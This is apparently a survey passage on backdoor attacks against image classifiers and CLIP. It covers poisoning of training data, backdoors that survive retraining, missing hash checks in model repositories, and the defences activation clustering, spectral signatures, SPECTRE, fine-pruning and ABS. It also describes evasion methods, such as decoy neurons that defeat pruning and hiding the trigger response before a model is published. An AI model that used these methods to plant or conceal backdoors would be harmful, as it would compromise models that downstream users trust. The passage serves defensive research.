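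An attacker can also backdoor CLIP through its training data alone. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) demonstrated this on collections of 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures, with no statistically significant loss of zero-shot accuracy. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on the 2.3 million pictures they could still download from the smaller collection. They added a 16 by 16 pixel patch to 0.01% of the pictures, about 230, and gave those pictures captions naming a banana. The resulting convolutional model classified every picture with the patch as a banana. For a vision transformer, they poisoned ten times as many pictures, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Both models were far weaker than OpenAI's, with zero-shot accuracies of 15% to 17% on ImageNet.

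Getting a few hundred pictures into a training dataset is not hard. Many web-scale datasets are lists of links, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can cheaply buy expired domains on such a list and serve different pictures from them.

### Retraining the whole encoder

Jia and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained only the classifier on top of it. Many users have to do the same. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider users whose devices lack the memory to compute gradients for a large encoder. They point out that almost all existing defences assume the user can train the entire network. The users most likely to download an encoder therefore often can't use these defences to remove a backdoor from it.

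Retraining the whole model reduced the latent backdoor's success rate to zero, but recent results are less reassuring. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that an attack on a CLIP encoder still succeeded 94.17% of the time on average after three rounds of training on 30,000 clean pictures from Flickr. That retraining was fairly light, though, and a new task with new classes could change the encoder much more.

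*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case by retraining every layer of ImageNet-trained networks to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes. With a ResNet-50, 2.3% of images carrying the latent backdoor's trigger received the attacker's label. That figure includes images that already belong to the target class, about one in 45 (2.2%), so the backdoor had no visible effect. Three other attacks designed to survive transfer reached between 7% and 22%, and the paper's own attack reached 87%.

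The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the network on data similar to what the user is likely to have, then computes a faint trigger pattern that covers the whole image and works on all the copies. The attacker trains the network on the new task and the backdoor together, then trains it again to suppress its response to the trigger, so that the published network rarely gives triggered images the attacker's label. The backdoor returns when the user trains the network on their own clean data.

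Learning the ordinary task at the same time as the backdoor seems to matter most for whether the backdoor survives retraining. When Jin and colleagues saved versions of the network at different stages, those that had learned the aerial task better tended to keep a stronger backdoor after retraining (correlation 0.54). Their explanation is that the backdoor then uses the same features as the task, so clean training is less likely to overwrite it. The pattern also matters, since random noise and a wave pattern worked before retraining but mostly failed afterwards.

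The attacker still has to predict the user's task. When the user retrained on a different collection of aerial photographs, the trigger changed 87% of eligible images to the target class with a ResNet-50, but only 49% with CLIP. In another test, the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user retrained on MNIST digits. The success rate was 0.04%, even though both datasets have the same ten digit classes.

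Retraining fewer weights doesn't reliably help either. Jin and colleagues tried LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a fixed network, and the attack succeeded 55% of the time in a single run. They also tested *CLIP-Inspector*, a detector by Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), which flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models. Full retraining removes some inherited backdoors, including the original latent one in these tests, but it doesn't prove that a model is clean.

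### Two repositories and their missing checks

These attacks on published models all work only if a user downloads the altered file. In the 2019 version of their paper, Gu and colleagues examined how this could happen at two popular sources of pre-trained models, the Caffe Model Zoo and the library that came with Keras, a deep-learning framework.

The Caffe Model Zoo listed 44 models, mostly for image recognition. Each listing linked to a description on GitHub, which linked to the weights, usually on a different server. The description was supposed to give the hash of the weights file, a short string computed from all its contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a user can compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the published one.

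Twenty of the 27 descriptions that the Zoo linked to gave no hash. The popular Network in Network model had one, but it did not match the file. Gu and colleagues suspect that its author updated the weights and forgot to update the hash. The model's description had 63 stars and 25 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch, so a malicious replacement might also have gone unnoticed.

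Caffe also had a script that downloaded models and checked their hashes correctly. It failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users were probably downloading the files by hand.

Keras downloaded weights automatically and stored a hash for each model, but a bug stopped its download function from checking the hashes. Gu and colleagues replaced a stored hash with zeros, and Keras still loaded the model without a warning. They reported the bug to the developers.

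With no working check to catch the change, an attacker could break into the server that held the weights and replace them. If the download used an unencrypted connection, someone on the network between the server and the user could also swap the file. Gu and colleagues did not find that anyone had done either.

### What a hash or a signature proves

A matching hash proves that the user has the same file that someone hashed earlier, but not who that person was. An attacker who controls both the file and the page that lists its hash can change both so that they still match.

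A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. The user still needs to know that the public key belongs to the publisher, and the publisher has to keep the secret key safe.

Neither check examines how the model behaves. The table applies them to the ways a backdoor can reach a user.

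| How the backdoor gets in | Hash on the download page | Signature from a known publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the file in transit | Reveals it, if the page is genuine | Reveals it |
| Someone replaces both the file and the hash | Does not reveal it | Reveals it |
| Someone alters a model and republishes it under their own name | Does not reveal it | Shows only that the original publisher did not sign it |
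| The publisher trains the backdoor deliberately | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |
| An honest publisher trains on poisoned data | Does not reveal it | Does not reveal it |

Checking only part of a model can also miss a backdoor. Companies sometimes pay a provider to adapt CLIP to their own classes. The provider trains a small additional network and leaves both encoders unchanged. Jindal and colleagues describe an attack that puts the backdoor in this small network and succeeds more than 99% of the time. The encoders would still match OpenAI's published files exactly.

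Gu and colleagues called for repositories to adopt the signatures and hashes already common for ordinary software. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the resulting list. But signing does little good if users accept unsigned models. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, a large public repository.

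*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the TrojAI programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), advises organisations to check where a model came from, but only as one of several protections. It calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet every outside dataset and pre-trained model it uses.

### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Researchers planted all the deliberate backdoors described so far in their own models or their own copies of published ones. This evidence includes no documented case of an attacker using a backdoor against an image classifier in real use. That is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because victims of a successful backdoor have little reason to investigate.

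Huang and colleagues found what they believe is an accidental backdoor in a published model. While searching the smaller caption collection for unusual pictures, they noticed 798 similar images of a birthday cake, all with the same caption about candles in the form of a number. These images made up about 0.03% of the collection, three times the share that had been enough to create the deliberate banana backdoor.

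They then searched for a pattern that would make a model connect any picture with that caption. They ran the search on their own CLIP model and on a model from the open-source project OpenCLIP that was trained on a larger collection of the same kind. Both searches recovered the birthday-cake trigger. Adding the recovered pattern to ImageNet pictures produced the cake answer 92.4% of the time in their own model and 98.9% in OpenCLIP's.

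A high success rate alone would not prove that training had created a backdoor, since Jindal and colleagues warn that such searches can also find patterns that fool clean models. The pattern's resemblance to the repeated pictures makes an accidental backdoor more likely. Even if nobody planted it, anyone with the released weights could exploit it by running the same search and adding the pattern to a picture.

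## Activation clustering and spectral signatures: searching the training data for poison

Huang and colleagues could find the birthday-cake pictures because they had the training data. Two methods published in 2018, activation clustering and spectral signatures, search an image classifier's training set for poisoned images. Both first train a network on the suspect data, which installs any backdoor the data contains, and then use that network's activations to identify the images responsible.

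Both methods rely on the fact that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. In the road-sign attack, for example, the network classifies a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but gives an altered stop sign the same label because of the sticker. The activations in the last hidden layer may therefore differ even though the label is the same. Gu and colleagues could find their trigger neurons because they knew the trigger, but a defender has to find the difference in activations without knowing which images contain the trigger.

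Only someone who holds the suspect training set can search it for poison, such as a company that trains its own model on data from outside contributors. The buyer of a finished model has no poisoned images to examine, and neither does a user who hires a dishonest trainer, because the trainer adds the poison after receiving the user's data. Both the buyer and the user need methods that inspect the network alone, such as Neural Cleanse.

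Poisoning percentages in this research often refer to one class rather than the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so 250 poisoned images equal 5% of the clean images in the target class but about 0.5% of the training set.

### Splitting each class in two

The procedure that Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) describe in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* has five steps:

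1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these records by class.
4. Reduce each record to about ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers say little about which images are alike.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means.

K-means starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. It always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is poisoned.

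The quickest test compares the sizes of the two clusters. A poisoned class should split into a large cluster of clean images and a small cluster of poisoned ones, while a clean class should split more evenly. Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. For each image, a is its average distance to the other images in its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the images in the other cluster. The image's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the class's score is the average over its images. The class's score is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap.

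In the slowest test, the defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the removed images. Let l be the number that receive their training label, and p the number that receive the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poison. A network trained without the poisoned examples doesn't learn to connect the sticker with speed limits, so it should classify the altered stop signs as stop signs.

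The table gives results for some of the classes, first with poison and then without.

| Class | Smaller cluster, % of class | Silhouette score | Retraining score l/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15 / 47 | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 2 | 15 / 43 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15 / 30 | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15 / 37 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29 / 45 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
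| Negative film reviews | 9 / 44 | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Only the retraining score separated every poisoned class from every clean one. The clean digit 4 split 30/70 and the poisoned warning signs split 29/71, so no size threshold could reliably tell them apart. The silhouette score was the same for warning signs with and without poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend retraining for this reason, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

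### Digits, road signs and film reviews

The split was nearly perfect in these tests. On MNIST, with 10% of each class poisoned, k-means on the network's activations put 99.97% of the images in the right cluster. Clustering the raw pixels was right for only 58.6%, worse than the 90% from labeling every image clean. Poisoned images are therefore much easier to separate by their activations than by their pixels.

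For road signs, the researchers used Gu and colleagues' attack on stop signs, with an image of a Post-it note as the trigger. Activation clustering separated all the poisoned images from the clean ones when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. The researchers could not install a working backdoor with 10% or less, so they did not test detection at those levels. For film reviews, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. With 10% of the negative class poisoned, the method again made no errors.

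Activation clustering can separate poisoned images from clean ones even when the clean images form several natural subgroups. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering separated the poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. The researchers argue that training gives the network no reason to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both have the same label, but it must still distinguish an ordinary 4 from the merged class, and the poisoned 4s keep much of that difference.

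The defender can then delete the poison and retrain from scratch, or give the poisoned images their correct labels and continue training. On MNIST, continued training took 14 passes through the relabeled images, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for retraining. The average error on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from about 33% to 0.7%.

### The direction of greatest variance

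Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image instead of dividing the class into clusters. Let R(x_i) be the network's activations for image x_i, and R̂ the average for all the images with the same label. Subtracting R̂ from every R(x_i) gives a matrix with one row per image. Its top right singular vector v is the direction in which the class varies most. The score of each image is

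τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)²,

which is its squared distance from the class average in that direction. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned images a class could contain, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring images from each class, and retrains from scratch.

A small example with two activations per image shows why this works. Suppose the clean images lie around the point (0, 0), with a variance of 1 in every direction. The poisoned images lie around (0, 8) with the same variance and make up 10% of the class. The horizontal variance of the whole class is 1. The gap between the groups raises the vertical variance to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 8² = 6.76, so the vector v is vertical.

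The class average is (0, 0.8), so a poisoned image at (0, 8) has a score of 7.2², or about 52. An honest image at (3, 0) is also unusual, but its score is only 0.8² = 0.64, because it differs from the others horizontally.

Tran and colleagues proved a general condition for this kind of separation. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, μ_D and μ_W the average activations of the honest and poisoned images, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

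‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a threshold along v that fewer than a fraction ε of the honest images exceed and that fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned images fall below. In the example, the squared distance is 64 and the requirement is 6 × 1/0.1 = 60, so the condition holds. With 1% poison the requirement rises to 600, and the groups would have to be about 24.5 apart instead of 8.

The proof generalises the arithmetic in the example. A gap Δ between the two averages adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line joining them. If this increase is large compared with σ², v must point mostly along that line. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its average, then limits the overlap between the groups.

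The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to the bird class, the average activation moved by 6.2 and the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. When they added mislabelled cars to the cat class, the average moved by 7.3 and the singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The squared distance between the groups, calculated from these figures, was too small for the guarantee in both cases, whether the attacker added 250 or 500 images. The method still removed most of the poison in their tests.

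### CIFAR-10 before and after removal

The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, in various colours and positions. The table shows some of the results, with success rates as percentages. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data gave triggered images the target label by mistake.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Clean network |
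|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The method missed the most poisoned images where the attack was weakest, but too few remained to restore the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% before and after removal. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of pets, which increased its natural variation. When they targeted this class with altered cars, no poisoned images remained after removal.

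This method removes images from every class and, as Guo and colleagues note, does not determine whether the dataset is poisoned. A defender who allows for 500 poisoned images per class would discard 750 from each, or 7,500 of CIFAR-10's roughly 50,000 images, even if none were poisoned. Removing that many from a smaller dataset might leave too few for training.

### When there is less poison

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested the same defence with fewer poisoned images. They changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled the pictures as deer. The table shows the attack's success rate (%) after each defence.

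| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 84.2 | 0.0 |

With 125 poisoned images, the attack was more successful with spectral signatures than with no defense, because the method removed clean images and left the poison in. The clustering column probably underrates activation clustering, because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster to remove images from but then removed a fixed number at random instead of discarding the whole cluster.

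A change to the two-dimensional example shows why less poison is harder to find. Suppose the class has a natural horizontal variance of 4 instead of 1. With 10% poison, the vertical variance is still 6.76, so v remains vertical and the poison stands out. With 1% poison, the vertical variance falls to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 8² ≈ 1.63, so v becomes horizontal. The poisoned images are just as far away from the honest ones as before, but they score no higher because the method no longer measures vertical distance.

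SPECTRE corrects for the natural shape of the class by rescaling the activations so that the clean images have equal variance in every direction. This step is called whitening. In the example, halving all horizontal distances reduces the horizontal variance from 4 to 1. The vertical variance is still 1.63, so v is vertical again and the poison becomes detectable.

The defender doesn't know which images are clean, and whitening with the variance of the whole class would also reduce the extra vertical variance that reveals the poison. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the clean images' mean and covariance, one that a small share of outliers can't change much. Such an estimate needs many examples, but Hayase and colleagues had only about 5,000 images per class, with 4,096 activations per image, so they first kept only the directions with the greatest variance. They chose the number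 of directions automatically by trying different values and selecting the one that made the remaining signal strongest.

SPECTRE then scores the images using a method from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which gives more weight to directions in which the whitened data still varies unusually. This is a compromise between using only the top direction, which can miss poison that differs from the honest images in several ways, and adding up the distances in all directions, which can hide a signal that lies in only one.

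SPECTRE also worked when the attacker put one of three different pixels in each poisoned training image and used all three together to activate the backdoor. With 500 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time after spectral signatures filtered the data, and never after SPECTRE did. SPECTRE also correctly identified the target class for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

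*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled datasets, in which a few synthetic images replace a large training set. SPECTRE separated the poison on images of house numbers, but its accuracy was at most 50% on STL10, a set of photographs, even though the experimenters specified which class to search. Like plain spectral signatures, it needs an estimate of the amount of poison. The plain spectral signature method is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) tunes it for models that process program code.

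### Faint pixels and correct labels

A faint trigger can defeat both early methods even when there are many poisoned images. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, added 1,000 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, each with a slight colour change to the same pixel. Even with the threshold set low enough to discard half of all the clean images, spectral signatures found only between 44% and 67% of the poison, depending on how much the pixel had changed, whereas discarding half the dataset at random would have found about 50%.

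Xiang and colleagues applied activation clustering only to the poisoned class and always removed the cluster with more poison, which required information no real defender would have. With that advantage, the method found between 62% and 85% of the poisoned images, but it still typically discarded about 1,800 of the 5,000 clean images in that class.

Their own method determines the number of clusters in each class from the data. It then blurs the images in each cluster slightly and checks how many change class. Blurring hardly affects the classification of clean images, but it weakens the altered pixel, so many poisoned images return to their original class. The method found at least 96% of the poisoned images and discarded no more than 0.4% of the clean ones. However, Guo and colleagues state that it assumes a one-pixel trigger, and a slight blur would probably not hide a large sticker.

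The attacker can also leave the labels correct, as in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the poisoned images also have no visible trigger. The experimenters told the spectral method which class to search. That class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the method was allowed to remove 135. For most pairs of classes, it removed none of the poisoned images. Some correctly labelled poison is easier to detect. SPECTRE found all the poisoned images from a different attack, which adds a visible patch to correctly labelled pictures. In one set of 125 of these images, spectral signatures found only one.

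According to Guo and colleagues, triggers that work only on images from one class also make poisoned and clean images harder to tell apart. They describe a defence that separates the activations into a part that identifies the object and a part for ordinary variation, such as lighting or pose. They assume that this variation is similar in every class, and treat a class as poisoned if it seems to contain two identities.

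An attacker who controls the training can teach the network to produce similar activations for poisoned and clean images, as Tan and Shokri showed in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019). Chen, Carvalho and colleagues had seen no obvious way for an attacker who only supplies data to do the same. Later attackers found methods, but these don't work reliably.

### Traces in pixels, activations and weights

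Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that ten attacks leave in the pixels, the activations and the weights. One of their measures for the activations was the silhouette score between clean and poisoned images. They knew which images were poisoned, so the scores show how far apart the two groups are, not whether a defender would find the poisoned images. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, where a poisoning rate of 5% is about 2,500 images and 0.3% is about 150.

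| Attack | Success at 5% (%) | Silhouette at 5% | Success at 0.3% (%) | Silhouette at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 0.507 | 100 | 0.355 |
| Blended picture | 99.8 | 0.473 | 94.8 | 0.276 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1 | 0.254 | 92.2 | 0.050 |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9 | 0.231 | 87.9 | 0.149 |
| Narcissus | 100 | 0.491 | 98.9 | −0.007 |

Images with the classic patch still separate clearly from clean images at the lower poisoning rate. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, designed to avoid this separation, leave much weaker traces. Narcissus, which keeps the correct labels, also leaves much weaker traces, but only at the lower rate. A silhouette score near zero means poisoned and clean images overlap almost completely, yet the Narcissus backdoor worked nearly every time.

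At 0.3%, however, Adap-Patch succeeded less than 3% of the time on each of the other three datasets. Tajalli and colleagues warn that an attack can leave little trace simply because it failed to install a backdoor. The silhouette score also varied with the type of network. On a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch always worked, but its score at 5% was 0.263, about half the score on the convolutional network.

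Different attacks left the weakest traces in the pixels, the activations and the weights. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours, changed the pixels least. Adap-Patch had the weakest trace in the activations, and Grond, whose designers aimed to hide it in the network's weights, had the weakest trace in the weights. Attacks that changed the pixels less tended to leave somewhat stronger traces in the weights (average rank correlation −0.28), while traces in the pixels and activations were almost unrelated (−0.09). A defender who finds nothing in the activations of the last hidden layer may therefore still find something in the weights.

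Some weaknesses that work like backdoors arise without poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 such weaknesses in 56 ordinary image and text models from the internet. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 93.8% of the validation images to a single class. Searching for poisoned training images would not reveal these weaknesses, because they don't come from poisoned data.

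## Fine-pruning and neuron stimulation: searching the network for trigger neurons

Someone who has only the finished network can't search its training data, but they can run clean images through it and record how each neuron responds. In 2017, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to be hard to detect because it is hard to explain how a trained network reaches its answers. But they thought a user might be able to find sections of the network that are never active during validation and inspect what they do. If the trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer of their road-sign network really were inactive on clean signs, such a search would find them.

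Two of the three researchers helped turn this idea into a defence. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) skipped the inspection, removed the inactive neurons and retrained the rest of the network.

### Removing neurons that clean images don't use

The defender is the customer of a dishonest trainer, who controls everything except the customer's private validation images. Fine-pruning has four steps:

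1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Continue in order of rising activation until clean accuracy falls below a level chosen in advance.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it a little further on clean images in small steps.

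A "neuron" here is a whole channel, so removing one removes a filter's output at every position in the image.

The reasoning is that a network able to learn a backdoor without losing clean accuracy must have spare capacity, which the backdoor uses. In the tests, pruning went through three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changed. The next responded only to the trigger, so the attack weakened while clean accuracy held steady. Pruning then removed neurons used to classify clean images, and clean accuracy began to fall.

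Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg reproduced three earlier attacks: Chen and colleagues' sunglasses backdoor in face recognition, a noise trigger that makes a speech recogniser classify each spoken digit as the next one, and the random-target attack on road signs. They first tried pruning alone, stopping once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on road signs.

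The attack success rate fell sharply only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A user can't see this drop, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, so they have to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers.

### An attacker who expects pruning

An attacker who knows about this defence can add decoy neurons to the network. The attacker trains the network on clean data, removes the inactive neurons, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data. If the smaller network can't learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, the attacker puts neurons back until it can. The backdoor then has to share neurons with the ordinary task.

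The customer specified the architecture, so the attacker must restore the missing neurons before delivery. The attacker gives these neurons their old weights but lowers their biases so that they stay inactive on clean images. When the customer prunes the network, these decoys are removed first, and the backdoor remains.

In the face network, about 84% of the layer's neurons were inactive on both clean and triggered images. Pruning did not reduce the attack's success until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On speech, reducing the attack's success to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. The attack succeeded 90% of the time on road signs instead of 99%, with almost no loss on faces and speech.

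A backdoor can share neurons with the ordinary task because a ReLU neuron can output any value from zero upwards, so the same neuron can respond weakly to a clean image and strongly to the trigger. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that clean images normally activate.

### Why fine-tuning needs pruning first

Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. An ordinary backdoor can survive in neurons that no clean image activates, because clean training hardly changes their weights, as in the transfer to Swedish signs. The pruning-aware backdoor is more vulnerable, because clean images activate its neurons and fine-tuning changes them. The table gives the results in per cent.

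| Attack | Success, no defence | Success after fine-tuning | Success after fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, plain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8 | 0 | 0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| Speech, plain | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Road signs, plain | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
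| Road signs, pruning-aware | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 82.0 | 87.4 |

Fine-pruning did at least as well as fine-tuning in every row and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The explanation for why fine-tuning fails fits the road-sign results best, but it doesn't fit the face results, where fine-tuning alone removed the plain backdoor completely. Some of the trigger neurons in the face network may also have responded to clean faces, or changes elsewhere in the network may have been enough to override them.

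Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also argue that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should use the plain attack. That is true for road signs, but on speech the pruning-aware attack survived fine-tuning slightly better, at 52.0% against 43.5%.

The road-sign results look weak, with success rates of 29% and 37% after the full defence. This attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. The success rate is also calculated in an unusual way, as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. A score of 28.8% means that the repaired network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with less than 1% before. Even a network without a backdoor would make some errors on triggered signs, and the one in Gu and colleagues' original test would have scored about 9% with the yellow square. That leaves roughly 20 to 28 points that the sticker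 alone would not explain.

Fine-tuning took only minutes on the researchers' processors, whereas training a network such as AlexNet from scratch could take more than six days. But the researchers offered no guarantee that fine-tuning would remove a backdoor. It starts from weights that the attacker chose, and the attacker might find a starting point from which clean training ends at nearby weights with the backdoor intact. They suggested that adding random noise to the weights first would help, and with enough noise this becomes the same as training from scratch.

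Fine-pruning also doesn't show whether the network had a backdoor. A clean network has inactive neurons too, and the user would prune and retrain it in the same way. The user doesn't learn the trigger or the target label, and gets no evidence against the trainer. Without the trigger, they also can't test whether the repair worked, just as they couldn't test for the backdoor before it.

### Turning up one neuron at a time

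A second method tries to determine whether a network has a backdoor. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, named it Artificial Brain Stimulation after the medical practice of applying a current to part of the brain and watching the response. It needs the network and one clean image per class. The tester sets a trigger neuron's activation directly instead of waiting for an image that activates it.

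The tester runs a clean image through the network and records every activation. They then pick one neuron, hold the others in its layer at their recorded values, and vary that neuron's activation while watching the class scores. In the paper's illustration, raising a neuron's activation from 20, its value on a clean image, to about 70 lifts the score of one class from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the predicted class.

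One image per class is enough because a trigger must send every image to the target class. An ordinary class occupies a limited region of the space of possible activations, but a backdoor resembles a long ridge running from one side of that space to the other, so a tester who varies the right neuron will cross it from any starting point.

In a ReLU network, the curve Z_t(v), which gives the score of class t for each value of v, is made up of straight segments. A tester could calculate it exactly, but with k later layers of N neurons each, the number of segments can grow as fast as N^k. Liu, Lee and colleagues therefore sample the curve, adding points wherever it bends to avoid missing a narrow peak.

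Many neurons raise some class for some image. To find the suspicious ones, the tester calculates for each neuron and class

E_t = min over images of [max over v of Z_t(v) − Z_t(v₀)],

where v₀ is the activation that the image itself produces, and images already in class t are left out. Taking the minimum rules out neurons that work on only a few images. The neuron's score is its largest E_t minus its second largest. In one CIFAR-10 network, a harmless neuron raised classes 0 and 7 by similar amounts, probably because it detected a feature they share, so its score was low. A trigger neuron tends to raise only the target class.

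A high score doesn't confirm that a neuron responds to a trigger, because the tester set its activation by hand and there may be no real image that produces it. So the tester uses gradients to search for a small patch that strongly activates the neuron while changing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. This is usually impossible for an ordinary neuron, since the same pixels also affect its neighbours, but a trigger learned in training can do it. The tester then pastes the patch onto clean images not used in the search. If the network's prediction changes to the same class for nearly all of them, it probably has a backdoor.

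### Results on 321 networks

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 networks with backdoors and 144 without. They trained most of these themselves, using nine triggers: five patches, two faint patterns and two Instagram-style photo filters. Most of the patches and patterns covered about 6% of the image. They also included Gu and colleagues' road-sign networks, and the face and age networks that the Purdue researchers had altered in 2017.

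For each network, they used the ten highest-scoring neurons to search for patches and recorded how often the best patch changed an image's class. The table gives the highest percentage for any clean network and the lowest for any type of trigger.

| Task and network | Clean networks, highest | Networks with backdoors, lowest |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 80 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80 | 90 |
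| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 60 | 90 |
| German road signs, VGG | 65 | 95 |
| ImageNet, VGG | 20 | 90 |
| Faces, VGG | 10 | 100 |
| US road signs, Faster R-CNN | 5 | 77 |

The two groups don't overlap in any row, but the gap for two of the CIFAR-10 networks is only ten points. The patches that worked on clean CIFAR-10 networks looked like antlers and made the networks classify other pictures as deer. These networks had learned a strong shortcut without an attacker, and the test can't be used to distinguish such a shortcut from a planted trigger. Only two of the 20 clean VGG networks reached 80%, and most were below 65%.

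The paper's abstract reports a detection rate above 90% in most cases. The detection accuracies, between 90% and 100%, are averages of how often the reconstructed patches worked, not the share of networks a tester would classify correctly. That share also depends on the chosen threshold. The clean separation in the table is better evidence that the method works.

Scanning took about two minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network and five hours for the face network, which has far more neurons to stimulate. When the researchers had no images and reconstructed one per class from the network, the patches became less reliable, falling below 80% for three of 23 networks with backdoors.

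Liu, Lee and colleagues also scanned 30 networks of unknown history from the Caffe Model Zoo, 15 that estimate age and 15 that classify gender. In one age network, a patch made 88% of test images come out as 25 to 32 years old, while the next highest figure for an age network was 57%. They call the network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". A patch made one gender network label 86% of images female, but other gender networks reached 83% and 80%, and high figures are much weaker evidence of a backdoor when there are only two classes. Nothing shows that anyone planted either pattern, but anyone who found the age patch could still use it, as with the birthday cake in OpenCLIP.

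### Do a few neurons carry the backdoor?

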